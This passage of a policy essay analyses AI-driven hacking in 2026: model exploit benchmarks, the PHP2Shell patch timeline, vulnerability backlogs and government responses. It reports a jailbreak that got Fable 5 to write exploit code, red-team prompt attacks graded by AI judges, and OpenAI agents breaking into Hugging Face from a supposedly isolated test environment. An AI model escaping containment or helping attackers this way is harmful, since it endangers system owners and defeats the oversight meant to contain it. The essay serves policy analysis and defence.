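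A later comparison gave similar results. In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026), which cites an article in WIRED. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, completed about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model completed 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

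Suppose a cheap model succeeds in one of every ten attempts at $2.50 each, and an expensive model succeeds in eight of every ten at $30 each. The cheap model then costs $25 per success and the expensive one $37.50. The cheap model loses this advantage if each failure risks alerting the target, or if it can't do some step at all. Ten thousand attempts with Kimi K3 might be no use against Chrome if the model never gets past the stage where it failed on all 41 flaws.

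The low prices also depend on someone continuing to publish the weights. After China's government proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their latest models and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026). Tests of published Chinese models may now understate what the companies can build.

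### Rich companies that lagged

The best evidence against premise 4 is that models from two of the world's richest companies scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test by Irregular in which a run counts only if the model completes a whole attack. Mythos Preview finished 29.2% of its runs and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 finished 16.6%, but Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished none, according to scores collected by Epoch AI.

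The comparison is fairer to Meta than to Google, because Meta released Muse Spark in the same week that Anthropic announced Mythos, while Gemini 3 Pro was about five months older. A model can also make a good deal of progress and still score zero, since one that completes nine tenths of every attack gets the same score as one that never starts. Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained some control over memory on more of the software flaws in ExploitBench than Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did.

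Still, neither Google nor Meta had a model comparable to Mythos in April 2026, though both had the money and the chips, and Google also had Project Zero, one of the best teams of vulnerability researchers. So premise 4 was false for at least some well-funded labs at that date. The two companies may have trained their models differently or given them less practice at long programming tasks, but neither has explained the result.

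Neither company seems to have published a later score on the same test, but Meta's models evidently improved. By August 2026, Meta had said that its AI had hacked another company, according to a BBC report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. One break-in doesn't show how Meta's models compare with Mythos, but the lag in this ability was probably a matter of months.

Model size doesn't explain the differences between the Chinese companies either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as Sivesind gives for GLM-5.2, but it did only somewhat better on ExploitBench. Z.ai then appears to have passed Kimi K3 by training its smaller model further.

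### Being first and following

A lab that follows has several advantages over the first to succeed. It knows the goal is reachable, which makes the spending much easier to justify. It can read how Anthropic and OpenAI ran their searches, train on public tests such as ExploitBench, and start from a free base model. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that AI labs had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop a rival from overtaking them. That has been roughly true of hacking since April. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted a few months, and its lead over the best open-weight models shrank quickly.

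There is much less evidence about what it takes to be first. Only Anthropic and OpenAI reached this level without an example to follow, and both had been training large models for years. Z.ai and Moonshot, which followed, had done less of this, but they too had large models and experienced staff before Anthropic announced Mythos. Their speed is therefore a poor guide to how long a new company would need, even one with unlimited money.

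## How long defenders need to fix what is found

A lab that catches up in four months gains little from a flaw that everybody has repaired by then, so the speed of attack matters only relative to the speed of repair. To fix a flaw, somebody first has to check that the reported flaw is real and tell the software's maker. The maker then writes and releases a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

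People who find flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the software's maker privately and publish the details only after a fix or a deadline. The usual deadline is 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Anthropic allows 45 more days, for the total of 135 it promised in April.

### Two flaws in PHP

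There is an unusually full public record for PHP2Shell, the name for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In one of them, PHP runs out of memory, stops partway through its work and jumps to a cleanup routine, which may treat half-built data as complete. An attacker who can influence that data may be able to run their own code on the server.

In *Black October*, Sundararajan writes that researchers raised the possibility of such attacks as early as 2004 but could not make one work. PHP's maintainers knew of the memory problem by 2024. According to their post-mortem, they did not think it was urgent and debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions.

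In August 2026, researchers at the company Calif built working exploits using AI tools and their own expertise. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found the same flaws independently.

This weakens the case for long deadlines, because keeping a flaw secret for months makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found about 6% of BUSBY's flaws in a typical year, but here three groups found the same flaws within about eleven weeks. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reports that Calif and Wiz both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which may explain the coincidence. An attacker could have used the same model. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the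 fix, and does not know how the attacker got the details.

The maintainers needed most of the 90-day deadline to fix the flaws. News reports place Calif's discovery in early or mid-August, nine to eleven weeks before the patch on 21 October. With a 30-day deadline, Calif would have published the flaws five to seven weeks before a fix existed, unless the deadline had made the maintainers work faster.

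Details still leaked early, and the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, moved the patch's release from 22 October to 21 October. Hindustan Times, citing CNBC, says Calif accidentally published a video of the exploit. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) instead attributes the leak to another security company, Chainguard.

### How attackers use a patch

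A patch is usually short, and an attacker can compare the program before and after it to see which check was missing. Releasing a fix therefore puts anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger. ExploitBench supplies the code of each fix, so it tests nearly the same task that an attacker faces after a patch is released.

Cloudflare, which protects many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement. It saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours, and the total soon reached millions, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*.

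Attempts cost almost nothing, though, and for the first few days nobody could confirm that one had succeeded. The security company Hacktron explains in a blog post, *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, that memory layout depends on how each server runs PHP, so an exploit written for one target rarely works on the next. Hacktron tested how long AI models take to adapt an exploit to a new target. The best closed models needed hours, and the open-weight models it tried failed.

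The first confirmed success came on 24 October, three days after the patch, against a honeypot, a decoy server that a researcher had set up in a configuration that is relatively easy to attack. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days, so if they had started on the day a patch was released, an organisation that installed every patch within two weeks would have been ahead of more than half of them. The same organisation would have been 11 days late against PHP2Shell.

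The first known break-ins at real organisations began at about the same time. The security company Dream found that attackers had scanned about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages ran PHP, picked out 240 and broken into 24 of them, plus one internal server. To take full control, they also used a Linux flaw that had been public since May, so the owners had missed an older fix as well. The whole sequence took under 15 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026).

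### Installing the fix

Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted PHP services that reveal their version. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that nearly a week after the release, owners had updated 11.2 million of these services, about a quarter, and 32.5 million were still vulnerable. Owners updated roughly 4.3 million on each of the first two days, and then the pace fell sharply.

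By early November about 29 million of 46 million services were still vulnerable, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). The number still vulnerable had therefore fallen by about 11% in the second week. At that rate, half of the 29 million would still be vulnerable in mid-December.

These counts are probably too high because Linux distributors often fix a flaw without changing the version number that Censys reads. But more than 60 million other services don't report a version.

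Many owners of PHP installations could not simply update. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of installations ran versions that the maintainers no longer supported. The PHP team wrote limited emergency fixes for some of these versions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*. Valtori, which runs IT for the Finnish state, warned that getting back to normal could take days or weeks. Perspectives Med's *PHP défaillant* explains that some systems needed testing first and the oldest needed larger changes.

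| Stage | PHP2Shell | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers learn of the memory problem, then researchers exploit it | 2024 to August 2026 | about two years |
| Working exploit to released patch | August to 21 October | 9 to 11 weeks |
| Advance notice to distributors, then public release | 20 to 21 October | 1 day |
| Release to first confirmed success by an attacker | 21 to 24 October | 3 days |
| Release to a quarter of known services fixed | 21 to about 27 October | nearly a week |
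| Release to 37% of known services fixed | 21 October to early November | about two weeks |

Owners who updated on the first day had to update again on 26 October, when PHP's developers fixed a flaw in Brotli, a compression library that PHP uses. Researchers first saw that flaw exploited that same day. Attackers also exploit flaws that have had fixes for months. Plex, which makes software for home media servers, released patches for four flaws in early August. Hacktron reports that attackers were still using those flaws in late October to plant cryptocurrency miners.

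### More reports than people can check

PHP2Shell got an emergency response from governments and large companies. Most flaws get far less attention, and there are many more of them than there used to be. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) cites a Yahoo Finance calculation that the US National Vulnerability Database, a public register, recorded nearly 17,500 flaws in October 2026, about four times as many as a year earlier. By the time the article was published, the total for 2026 had passed 100,000, more than for 2024 and 2025 combined.

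The number of serious flaws at the 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracks began to rise in spring, reaching about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,410 flaws, more than the company fixed in all of 2025, according to Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* (2026).

Attackers have always left most discovered flaws unexploited, and the share they exploit may well fall if AI finds large numbers of minor ones. A fourfold increase in recorded flaws could therefore lead to a smaller increase in attacks. But somebody still has to read every report to find out which flaws matter.

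Software makers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos found by the April announcement, but this is weak evidence of how fast they work, because the search had been going for only a few weeks and many of them had probably not received a report yet. Companies with early access have done much better since. By mid-May Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox, according to Schneier. Microsoft was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos with defenders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that researchers apparently used Claude to find many of the flaws in Microsoft's October update.

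Unlike Mozilla and Microsoft, most open-source projects have no paid security team and cannot send updates straight to their users. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, its director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Barron told Reuters that the number of proposed changes to PHP's code had almost doubled within a year but the number of contributors had not, according to The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*.

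If a project could just keep up with last year's reports and now gets twice as many, its backlog grows by a month's work every month. After four and a half months, a new report waits four and a half months for its turn, so all of Anthropic's 135 days pass before anybody looks at it. The project can protect its users better by dealing with the worst reports first, but only if it can tell quickly which ones are worst.

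The quality of the reports makes a big difference. In the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), a security engineer describes scanning PHP projects with automatic tools and producing a working demonstration of each finding. All the maintainers who had got in touch offered to check the findings themselves, and only one exchange was unfriendly. That was in June, before the emergency. Many maintainers do this work in their spare time, and the foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) suggests that they ask reporters to allow up to two weeks for a first assessment.

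Money could help, but most of it hasn't gone to the people who decide whether a fix is safe to release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offers $100 million in credits for using Mythos, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can pay for finding flaws and writing fixes, but not for the people who approve them.

### Black October

Security specialists gave October 2026 this name after a run of serious incidents in the middle of the month. Some were discoveries rather than attacks. A researcher reported weak keys behind certificates from the company eMudhra, which could have let attackers impersonate genuine websites. GitLab, a platform where companies store their code, fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity score. Two weeks later, Hacktron knew of no confirmed misuse of either.

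Others were attacks carried out in large part by AI. On 19 October Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to hack into more than 100 companies. Two days later Microsoft said a hacker was using an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations.

The best attempt to measure the harm is a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, mostly about the break-ins they had investigated. Most reported steep rises in October, many of them between 30 and 100 percent, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Sygnia, an Israeli company, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June.

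The increase varied by firm. Rapid7's incidents rose by 41%, but the number of critical ones stayed level. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) reports that Sophos and Huntress had about as many cases as a year earlier, though Sophos billed 23% more hours. Some of the increase at other firms probably reflects caution. Wiz's figure was a threefold rise in requests to investigate *suspected* breaches, and anyone with a vulnerable PHP server had good reason to request an investigation. The survey is good evidence that attacks increased and that there were too few people to respond to them, but weaker evidence that the number of serious breaches doubled.

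Attackers may be short of people too. Sygnia's chief executive said that when one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and would get back to them.

Precautions against PHP2Shell disrupted far more services than confirmed break-ins did. The US National Security Agency told organisations to take websites offline if they could not fix them at once. Britain took 32 government services offline, and in Japan the bank Mitsubishi UFJ, the airline ANA and East Japan Railway suspended some services. By early November, break-ins had been confirmed on a few dozen machines.

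There is good evidence that AI helped find the PHP flaws, but less that attackers used it to exploit them. The group that broke into the firewalls had Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi among its tools, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*. However, Dream has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The largest loss of the month was the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, but the date alone is no reason to think that the thieves used AI. Some people suspected that AI was used in an attack on refrigerators in French supermarkets. Researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to write exploits for the same refrigerators in 28 minutes for about $6, so AI could have been involved, but nobody has confirmed that it was.

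### Who gains in the end

Anthropic hopes to give defenders "a durable advantage", and Schneier expects them to gain the upper hand over attackers eventually. Once users have installed the fix for a flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. The stock of old flaws is also limited, and Jake Williams, of the security company Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit." But a stronger model can find flaws that a weaker one missed, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox after Mythos had searched it.

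Programmers also keep adding new flaws, so the number in a program depends on how fast they are added and how fast they are removed. Suppose programmers add 100 serious flaws a year to a program, and reviewers find and fix 10% of all the flaws in it each year. The number of flaws settles at about 1,000, because 10% of 1,000 is 100. The 10% is plausible, since Ablon and Bogart's figures imply that outsiders found between 6% and 13% of BUSBY's flaws a year. If AI lets the reviewers fix 50% a year, the number settles at about 200. If AI also triples the amount of new code and the code is no better than before, it settles at about 600, which is still fewer than 1,000.

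New code may well become more secure. Google's Android team has been moving to Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. According to the software company ownCloud, which cites the team's figures, memory errors fell from 76% of reported flaws in 2019 to under 20% by 2025. A share can fall just because other kinds of flaw become more common, but Google also found only one memory error in about five million lines of Rust, and caught it before release. Rust does much less to prevent logic flaws.

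The best argument against the optimists is that some owners never install fixes. Every patch makes their machines less safe, because attackers can study it to find another way in. Schneier accepts that many systems can't be patched or don't get patched, and that finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, so he expects a more dangerous period before a safer one. His forecast is plausible for browsers and phones, which mostly update themselves. It is much less plausible for the millions of servers that still ran PHP 7.4 four years after its last regular update. For these, the dangerous period could last as long as they are online.

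Better searching raises the count of recorded flaws whether defenders are winning or losing, so the count can't settle the dispute. A better test would be to search the same well-maintained programs every year, with the best model available and the same budget, and to record how old each flaw is. If the searches find fewer flaws each time and most are in old code, the stock of flaws is running out. If many are in code written since the last search, programmers are adding to it.

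For everyone else, the most useful figure is the share of machines still vulnerable when attackers first have a working exploit. For PHP2Shell, that share was more than three quarters of the services whose version Censys could read. A much lower share for the next flaw of this kind would be evidence that defenders are catching up.

### Hours instead of days

Installing patches faster is riskier, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple had outages that they blamed on internal problems, and the head of Palo Alto Networks later told analysts that patching and configuration changes were partly responsible for recent outages. An organisation that installs every patch immediately has less time to test, so it needs a quick way to undo a bad update.

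Peter Haigh of the NCSC nevertheless advises organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). He also tells them to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly. Haigh concedes that only the urgency of this advice is new. October's dates support him for systems that anyone on the internet can reach. US federal agencies were required to deal with PHP2Shell by 29 October, eight days after the patch and five days after the first confirmed exploit.

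## How fast governance would have to act

According to premise 6, institutions respond in years while the ability to find and exploit software flaws improves in months. Some institutions were much quicker in 2026. In June, the US government issued an order that took Anthropic's newest models off the market three days after their release. But new laws were about as slow as described in the premise, and several of the quick measures achieved little.

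### Laws measured in doublings

The governor of Illinois signed a law on frontier AI models in July 2026, and the audits it requires begin in 2028, about 18 months later. AISI estimated in February that the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best models would handle tasks about 14 times as long when the audits begin as when the governor signed the law. At AISI's older figure of one doubling every 8 months, the tasks would be about 5 times as long.

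The European Union took longer, at 64 months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for the most capable general models in August 2026. Lyptus's doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 suits this period best and gives 6.5 doublings, or a factor of about 90. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months would give a factor of more than 12,000, but AISI estimated it only for models since late 2024.

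The law is less hopeless than these factors make it look. Europe took 64 months to create the power to act, but using it could take far less time. As Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, the Commission can now demand information about a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk, test the model, and restrict its availability if necessary. Nobody had to foresee Mythos in 2021, because lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and those rules do not depend on any particular hacking skill.

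Companies may also act before a law applies. In November 2026, Tencent and Moonshot weakened the offensive abilities of their latest models while the Chinese government's export ban was still only a proposal. A 14-fold increase in task length does not mean 14 times as much damage, because defenders use the same models and the doubling time may not hold for 18 months.

Laws can also take effect later than planned. Riegler and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A law that names a fixed test or level of skill will therefore probably be out of date when it takes effect. Letting an authority choose the tests makes this less likely.

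### The response in 2026

| Step | Date | Time after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | Could anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts Project Glasswing | 7 April 2026 | same day | no, company's own policy |
| US executive order on testing before release | 2 June 2026 | 56 days | not against AI companies |
| US export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 66 days | yes |
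| Five Eyes warning | 22 June 2026 | 76 days | no |
| OpenAI's first "Critical" model in cyber | 1 September 2026 | 147 days | no, company's own policy |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 175 days | no |
| Illinois audits begin | 2028 | about 21 months | yes |

The only binding step within a year of Mythos relied on an existing law. Premise 6 therefore fairly describes new legislation but is wrong about governments that already have the power they need.

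Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), a law firm briefing, counts more than 1,800 AI-related bills in 46 US state legislatures by July. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without a law requiring it to. It used staged access, which means releasing a model to vetted defenders first and to others later or with limits. Many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs similar programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak.

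How long this head start lasted depends on which rival one counts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public after 16 days, but it was weaker at exploits. Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3 at the end of August, nearly five months after the announcement. Anthropic gives software makers at most 135 days before it publishes a flaw, so the deadlines for all the flaws it had reported by 7 April had passed by 20 August, about a week before GLM-5.3's release. The head start over GLM-5.3 was therefore just long enough for a software maker that took the full 135 days to write a fix, but much too short for owners who install fixes as slowly as many owners of PHP servers did in October.

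A developer can also change its terms of access whenever it likes. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. On 6 October it began letting security professionals apply for three levels of access to its most capable models. No government could have changed a licensing scheme that quickly, but nobody outside the company can hold it to these terms.

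### Thresholds and tests before release

OpenAI grades its models by how dangerous they could be and adds safeguards as the grade rises. In February 2026 it treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In September it put GPT-6 Astra in the top grade, "Critical". Only seven months separated the two decisions, enough time for about one and a half doublings at AISI's rate, so an annual review could have missed a whole grade.

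But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, between those two decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the models were running with reduced safeguards in an environment OpenAI wrongly believed was isolated. They argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how companies deploy and contain them. Rules about release can't help if a model escapes during the tests meant to determine whether it is safe to release.

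The US government's testing programme has the same gap. By mid-May, CAISI had agreed with three more companies to test their models before release, according to Just Security. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order lets companies refuse and gives officials no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

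A thirty-day delay is short even at the current pace, since a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows by about 16% in a month. Testers can also finish in less than thirty days. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights.

Agreeing on what a result means is harder. On 4 August the White House went through its model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but refused to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about this. A company that can't read the criteria can't prepare for them, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them evenly.

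### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the afternoon of 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in US use of export controls.

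The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later emerged that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

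Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and other less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. These are Anthropic's own tests, and it had an obvious interest in the result. CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them "extraordinarily strong".

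Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also wrongly blocks more ordinary programming requests. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

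The episode is strong evidence that a government can act fast. Years earlier, Congress had given officials the power to act, as it had with the US aviation regulator.

The order did much less well as a security measure. If Anthropic's tests are right, it kept foreigners from a technique that gave them almost nothing they couldn't get from GPT-5.5, which remained available throughout. The defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those outside the United States were still waiting to get it back on 30 June. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. An ally that builds its defences on an American model now has to plan for losing it during an attack.

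In the government's defence, officials could not have known on 12 June that the jailbreak was minor. They had no agreed scale for judging it, so they had to choose between a recall and doing nothing. In return, Anthropic also promised earlier access for government testers, computing power for their research and faster reports of misuse.

### Advice and promises

Ten days after the order, the heads of the Five Eyes agencies warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They ask organisations to disconnect whatever does not need outside access, install patches faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for break-ins. They acknowledge that none of this advice is new, and they propose no limits on AI models.

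The Five Eyes agencies do not cite secret intelligence for their forecast, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. The article also reports that the agencies expect advanced AI hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, but their statement contains no such date.

Officials had recently seen how quickly an assessment can go out of date. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's NCSC reported on 30 March that the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company, but that none had finished it. Eight days later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which soon finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack.

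The warning took little effort and went out quickly, but there is little sign that it changed much. Four months later, when attackers first had a working exploit, most of the PHP services that Censys could assess were still vulnerable, though the share might have been even higher without the warning. US federal agencies, by contrast, had a binding deadline.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team and an outside auditor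 check the monitoring, and have independent directors review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

The companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That leaves about three months between signing the accord and hiring auditors, compared with 18 months in Illinois. But a company that misses the deadline breaks no law, and the companies agreed only to "aim" for a first board review by the end of January.

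The accord is fairly well suited to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the promised controls are meant to catch models that get into other people's systems. It does little to stop criminals from using downloaded models, and none of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models signed it.

Existing laws might do more. If companies are already liable for harm under them, a court could hold a company responsible without waiting for a new statute, though usually only after the damage. Baker Botts reports that a new White House group is considering whether companies are already liable, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, is investigating several AI companies. Trump announced the group on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

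### How much time restrictions buy

Just Security writes that restricting a model's release "only buys time". That time can help defenders a lot, since four months is long enough to fix most of the flaws a search has found. Restrictions may also slow down the followers, because a company can't distil a model it can't access. In September the NSA (2026), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

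Riegler and colleagues think restrictions are necessary but will delay attackers less than many people in the debate assume. They argue that the ability to attack comes from the model, the scaffold and the way people use them together, so withholding one model leaves the other parts available. They tested this with a tiny model of 1.2 billion parameters and a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws. The system found all nine when its scaffold was full of hand-made tools, but without those tools the model could not trigger any of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two.

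However, this experiment is nearly as good an argument for restrictions. Ordinary security tools did almost all the work, and another part of the system had already made the one discovery credited to the model. The researchers had also tuned the scaffold on these same nine flaws over five versions. An attacker without a strong model would need months of such expert work and, on this evidence, would end up with a system suited to one small program. Riegler and colleagues reply that the state-backed groups and organised criminals the policy targets already have such experts, and that anyone can copy a published scaffold.

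The argument is stronger where it relies on other people's work. AgentFlow, a system that automatically looks for better scaffolds, used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, two of which allowed an escape from the sandbox. The search ran on 192 processors for a week. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per processor per hour, it would have cost about $65,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

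The June order lasted less than three weeks, but that only shows how long officials kept one restriction in place. To estimate how much time restrictions gain, one has to look at how long rivals take to catch up.

AgentFlow's result concerns finding flaws, where restricting the best model probably gains very little time. For exploiting flaws in hardened software, which is the most dangerous use, restrictions seem to gain a few months, because no open-weight model had clearly matched Mythos at it four months later. That delay depends on no other developer releasing an equally strong model, and AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos show how easily that condition can fail.

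### Who gets protected

Critics also object that limits hinder defenders, for example by leaving them without Mythos 5 for two weeks or by blocking harmless requests through Fable 5's classifier. Attackers who use an open-weight model avoid these limits. The usual answer is staged access, which gives defenders the model first and with fewer blocks. This works for Microsoft and Mozilla, but Glasswing had only about fifty partners in April, and Just Security points out that schools, hospitals and utilities were not among them. It expects many such organisations to move their systems to a few large companies that do have access. The move would probably make these organisations safer, but a mistake by one of those companies would then affect a large part of the economy.

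A related complaint is that Anthropic, a private company, decided who was safe in April. Just Security reports that European governments asked why an American firm should make decisions that affect their national security. But somebody had to choose in the first weeks, and only Anthropic knew what the model could do. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be better suited to such work in the medium term.

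Governments are not necessarily more generous than labs in granting access. The US administration reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to its model. Drawing up a list before the next such model appears, including hospitals and the maintainers of important open-source software, would leave less to the judgment of labs and governments. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allies negotiate guarantees of access in advance for similar reasons.

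### Rules that could keep up

Officials need to agree on what will trigger action before a model appears, because the June dispute was mostly about how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can learn it. A jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result, so Amazon's would score zero or close to it if Anthropic's tests are right.

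That is a sensible design, but companies with models to sell wrote it. It also has a flaw that would get worse over time, because the baseline rises whenever somebody releases a better model. If ten releases in a row each add 10%, every one looks minor, yet together they multiply the ability by 2.6. Adding a fixed standard, such as whether a model can finish a certain cyber range without help, would catch this.

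A rule based on a poorly chosen measure can also penalize the safer product. Riegler and colleagues sent 225 automated attacks to each of two older models, asking for explosives instructions, phishing emails and help with hacking. An AI judge scored 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, and 61% of those on GPT-4o. One of the researchers then read the replies the judge had counted as successes, and found usable harmful content in 46% of all attacks on GPT-4o and in none on Claude. A rule against any model scoring above 30% with the AI judge would have banned both. The researcher kept no record of individual decisions, but three automated graders also found far more harm in GPT-4o's replies.

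Governments also need testers who are already at work when a model arrives. The two institutes could assess Kimi K3 in a week because they had the staff and the range ready. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, slightly longer than one doubling, so a team that starts on a new test only after models beat the old one will always be behind. Some testers should also work independently of developers. Riegler and colleagues argue that a developer's own result is only a lower bound, since someone with a better scaffold or more computing power may get more out of the same model.

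Finally, somebody must be able to act on the results within weeks. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after releasing the model, and Z.ai waited about two weeks with GLM-5.3. Britain and the United States can't stop a Chinese company from publishing, but they could use those days to warn software owners and bring forward urgent patches. For a domestic model, an authority could order a temporary halt.

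The June order suggests that such a power should include a transparent process. Anthropic objected to the lack of one but said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases by law. An order could, for example, lapse after 30 days unless officials publish their evidence. The whole June dispute would have fit within that time. Adding a week of testing makes 37 days, during which the horizon would grow by about 20% at AISI's rate.

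### Acting on a forecast that may fail

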